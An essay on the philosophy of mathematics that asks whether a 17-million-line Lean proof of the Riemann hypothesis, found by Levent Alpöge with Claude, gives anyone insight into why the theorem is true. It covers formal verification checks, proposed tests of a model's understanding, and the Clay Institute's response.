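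Burge's permission to believe lapses when there is a reason for doubt, and many mathematicians did doubt the 1976 proof. A simpler version with 633 arrangements followed in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the whole argument with a proof assistant. Burge can say that this work removed doubts, while Tymoczko can say that it supplied better empirical evidence. Their dispute is about how people know that four colours are enough, and neither of them shows that anyone can learn why from the list of arrangements.

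### Proofs that show why

The digits 1 to 9 form a square on a calculator's keypad. Reading the three digits of any row, column or diagonal in either direction, and then back again, gives a six-digit number. The top row gives 789987, and the left-hand column, read upwards, gives 147741. All sixteen numbers made this way are multiples of 37.

One way to prove this is to divide each of the sixteen numbers by 37. Another is to notice that the digits in any line are equally spaced, so they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

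111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221(91a + 10d),

and 1,221 is 33 × 37. Both proofs are valid, but the sixteen divisions leave the result looking like a coincidence.

The philosopher Marc Lange, who uses this example, holds that a proof explains a striking similarity between cases if it derives the similarity from something else the cases have in common. In 1978, Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of the things it is about, so that changing the property changes the theorem in a way one can follow. In this example, the property is the equal spacing of the digits. The digits 0, 4 and 8 are equally spaced, although they don't form a line on the keypad, and 048840 is 37 × 1,320. The digits 1, 2 and 4 are not equally spaced, and 124421 leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 37. Someone who had only done the sixteen divisions would have no reason to expect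 either result.

Like the sixteen divisions, the computer's part of the four-colour proof deals with each case separately. Some common feature may make all the arrangements reducible. If there is none, Lange would have to call that part of the theorem a coincidence. A formal check can't show whether such a feature exists, because Lean's kernel would accept both the sixteen divisions and the argument from equal spacing.

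### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, at a predictable average rate. The Clay Mathematics Institute explains that the Riemann hypothesis is about how far the primes deviate from that average. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions estimates how many primes there are up to x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 130. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the error is less than (√x ln x)/(8π), which is about 550 at a million.

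Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had found that multiplying together a factor 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) for every prime p gives the same function. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn Lab, 2026) explains that this works because each whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and linked the errors in the prime count to the places where the function equals zero. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½. If one had real part 0.9, the error would sometimes grow roughly like x to the power 0.9 instead of √x.

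By 2021 computers had confirmed that about the first twelve trillion of these zeros have real part ½. Like the program that adds odd numbers, such calculations can go on forever without proving the general statement.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. It also covered the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to related functions that describe, for example, the primes ending in 7. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of the announcement. Its timeline runs from a related result that OpenAI published on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

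Alpöge described the proof as based on Sergei Stepanov's argument about a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns curves instead of whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each one. A polynomial of degree 600 has at most 600 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there are at most 60 points. Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. According to Alpöge, the proof replaces these repetitions with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

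### Four checks

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. It followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the announcement.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement means what it should. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. He also found that, of the 290 results OpenAI had released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. This check was fairly easy in the Riemann case because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had vetted it.

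Next, other people have to compile the code, which means running it through Lean from start to finish. When Buzzard tried this with Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 cores. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got identical copies of the raw proof.

Code can also prove a different statement from the one its theorem's name suggests, for instance by changing a definition. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves and found them to be the same.

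Finally, there may be a mistake in Lean itself. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, therefore examined the raw proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two of them come with formal proofs that they never accept a false proof. Those formal proofs assume set theory, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

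Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs. Accepting the theorem on this basis is therefore very safe, meaning that one could not easily have gone wrong, and probably safer than accepting most theorems in journals. But Buzzard remarked that nobody yet knew why the theorem is true.

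This makes Burge's reply to Tymoczko harder to apply. When one mathematician tells another about a theorem, the first normally has their own reasons for believing it, which the second can inherit. If nobody has grasped the proof, it is unclear whose reasons a reader of the certificate inherits. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a related point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority, and says he does not *know* they are true until he has studied them himself. His standard is about right for insight but very strict for knowledge, since few mathematicians could meet it for all the theorems they use.

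### Who might have had the insight

Lean's kernel checked every step of the proof, which no person has done. But it applies the same few rules to each step and represents nothing about how the steps work together. It would also accept a valid proof a thousand times shorter, or one full of detours. If someone changed a definition, the kernel might reject the old proof, but it couldn't suggest what to do instead. It meets none of the conditions for grasping a reason, and its simplicity is a large part of why people trust it.

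The case for Claude is stronger, because it can't have copied a proof that nobody had written. Someone who understood what Stepanov's repeated zeros achieve, and what could do the same for whole numbers, might also have suggested √X, as Claude did. But Alpöge didn't report what led to the suggestion. A system that makes many suggestions and keeps those that survive checking can find a good one without grasping why it is good. Alpöge also has an interest in Claude looking good, since he works for the company that makes it, and he chose this example from what he described as tens of them.

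The proof's length is also hard to interpret. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes what Alpöge later said of the proof's contents: "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Someone who fully understood the proof could identify the unnecessary parts. Claude may have been unable to do this, or nobody may have asked it to. First proofs by people are also often much longer than necessary. And 17 million lines may be too much text for a model to process at once, in which case no single run of Claude would have had the whole argument in its context.

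Anthropic reported an earlier episode, from August 2026, in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function. Claude was sceptical of the result at first, then offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A careful mathematician would behave the same way, but this is only weak evidence of insight, because the experiments on written self-correction showed that a model's expressions of doubt sometimes have no effect on its conclusions.

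Alpöge himself understood part of why the proof works. He says he was working on a way to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He can say which ideas the proof came from, what was missing and what took its place. This gives him some insight into why a proof of this kind might work, but he has also said that he still has to do his best to understand the argument. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, wonders how much of Alpöge's success with AI reflects skill and how much reflects access to better models and more computing power. Both may matter to how much credit he deserves, but neither shows how much of the proof he understands.

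An AI-assisted result about fluids from September 2026 is a useful comparison. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that the equations for certain idealised fluids, with a smooth external force, can break down in a finite time. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. The method is to keep adding small, rapidly varying waves to a solution. The slower waves already there amplify the new ones until the new ones dominate, and then the process repeats. AI contributed significantly to the proof, but Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking it. Being able to explain a proof to an expert by phone, and answer his questions, is much better evidence of insight than having released it.

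That leaves the whole arrangement of Alpöge, Claude and the checkers. A group can sometimes do what none of its members can. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a navigation team works out a ship's position, with some sailors taking bearings, another recording them and another drawing lines on a chart. The Riemann arrangement tracks the truth better than Alpöge or Claude alone, because the checkers reject their mistakes. Alpöge also said that the method extended easily from the original hypothesis to the generalised one, which is some evidence that the arrangement can use its reasons in new cases.

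However, a navigation team plots its bearings on one chart, which someone can use to choose a course. If Alpöge has the plan, Claude has the details of separate steps and the kernel gives only a verdict, the parts of the reason the theorem is true may never be combined in a form that anyone can use. The group would then have produced and certified an explanation, if the proof contains one, without understanding it. The best evidence of whether the group understood it would be how well it answered new questions about the proof.

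### Three tests for the model

One test is to ask the model to shorten the proof. Some shortening requires no insight, since a simple program can delete a lemma, run Lean again and restore the lemma if the check fails. The model would have to do much better than that program, just as the argument from equal spacing does better than sixteen divisions. If it replaced thousands of cases with one argument that covers them all, it would probably have found something the cases have in common.

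A second test is to have the model isolate the main idea. Models can already write good mathematical explanations. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a trial in which experts judged solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and exposition. At least one AI system received a passing grade on seven of them. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes another case, in which someone asked Claude for a better-written version of OpenAI's hard-to-read proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem about the limits of approximation, and got one.

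But a well-written explanation may not match the proof that Lean checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the result's Lean proof did not correspond to its written proof. An examiner should therefore ask the model to connect its main idea to particular lemmas in the code, and to predict what would go wrong without them. For example, the examiner could ask what the argument would prove if the chain of theta lifts were much shorter than √X, and then have the model write that proof for Lean to check.

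The third test, adapting the proof to a changed problem, is the most revealing. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has a symmetry very like the zeta function's but can't be written as a product over primes. It has nontrivial zeros off the critical line, so the corresponding hypothesis is false for it. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail somewhere when applied to this function. Like the pupil asked about the missing corner dot, a model that has insight into its proof should be able to identify the first lemma that fails and say whether anything weaker still holds. Answering only that the function has no product over primes wouldn't be enough, since a model could find that in any textbook on the subject.

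These tests work best before mathematicians publish their own explanations, because a model could learn from those. Examiners should also give the same questions to a model that has not seen the proof. Passing the tests would still not show that a model meets the third condition of the working definition, that it accepts the theorem because of the reason it grasps. Mathematicians have assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and there is now a certificate as well, so a model has other grounds for asserting it. To test the third condition, an examiner could plant a subtle error in an important lemma, withhold Lean, and see whether the model still accepted the argument.

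### A quick simplification and some late corrections

Some machine-made proofs have been obscure only briefly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold together. Each condition lists three true-or-false variables with a value for each, and holds if at least one of them has its listed value. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts for n variables, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred. According to the hypothesis, no method could avoid exponential growth, although the exponent might be some fixed fraction of n. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made refutation with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

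The Lean proof gave people a reason to believe that the hypothesis was false, and the simpler proofs helped them see why. Those researchers passed the first test and probably the second, which is good evidence of their own insight but weaker evidence of the AI system's. The original proof must have contained something that people could extract, but a system can produce a usable idea without recognising it in its output. Anthropic announced its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that a Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. This is evidence that no person supplied the insight, but it isn't evidence that the model had it.

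By contrast, people understood the arguments in the classification of finite simple groups long before any machine certified them. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the basic components of all finite groups, as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem places all of them in a few infinite families, except for 26 called sporadic groups. The proof takes up about 15,000 pages by many authors. Daniel Gorenstein declared it complete in 1983, but it had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004.

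In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents had produced a Lean version in 24 days. The work exposed further errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Specialists had read, taught and built on these arguments, so their understanding had not prevented mistakes. They could still have had insight into the theorem, just as a pupil who miscounts one border of dots can still grasp why the odd numbers add up to squares. But nobody had insight into any step that was false, however clear it seemed.

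The certificate also depends on the definitions in the formal statement being right. Buzzard noted on Xena that the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He wrote that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable if the worry is that a wrong definition left a genuine group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and could not be proved. But a theorem that says only that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true if the list had an extra entry. Only someone who understands sporadic groups would notice that mistake.

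### Whether certification is enough

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, asked in *After Math* (2026) whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it solved chess. They raised this after OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations but before the Riemann proof. Their later answer, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, is that certified results alone don't achieve what proofs are for. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because they provide reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word. To do this, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, so that other mathematicians can in principle check it for themselves. They add that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without some grasp of the ideas that make it true.

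This argument relies heavily on the phrase "in principle". A very patient person could in principle check 17 million lines of Lean, since each step follows a stated rule, while in practice no one person is likely to check all 15,000 pages on finite simple groups. If checkability were what mattered, the Lean proof might do better than the human one. De Toffoli and Duede's appeal to ideas is more convincing. The pages on groups contain ideas that specialists can explain to each other and use elsewhere, but so far hardly anyone can do that with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

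Others put reliability first. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". In 1998 he announced a heavily computational proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The referees said they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but couldn't check everything, so Hales led a project to formalise it, which finished in 2014.

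On this view, the Riemann proof is still valuable. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already worked out hundreds of consequences of the hypothesis. These are now all theorems, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis holds. But mathematicians also hoped that a proof would give them new ideas to apply to other problems, and certification alone doesn't provide those. Williams reports that the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains such ideas.

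Tao accepts that certification is valuable but treats it as an early stage. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, he divides the solution of a problem into five steps: finding a proof, verifying it, communicating it, having other mathematicians digest it, and working it into the standard theory. AI has greatly accelerated the first two, and the later steps fell behind when OpenAI, Alpöge and others began to release major results in quick succession. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three results by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last.

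Better writing by machines would help with communication, but Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the difficulty lies. Tao still has a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain covered in his own frustrated notes, and says he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers. A text that makes hard and easy steps look alike is pleasant to read but hard to learn from, and it could make readers feel they understand a proof when they understand little of it.

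Tao (2026) raised another worry in September, about the equations for fluids. An AI solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". This is plausible, because people may lose interest in a problem once they know the answer, but it doesn't always happen. In October 2026 AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from one edge of the region where they could lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis*, human experts have worked through that proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering". Interest in the full hypothesis hasn't faded either. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about its proof.

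The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, so it has to take a position on these questions. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but did not award the prize or say whether it would. It expects reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It acknowledges that its rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but holds that the principles behind them remain valid and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". By this standard, the four checks deal only with correctness. If Claude passed all three tests before any mathematician could follow the argument, the standard would still not be met, because it requires human understanding.
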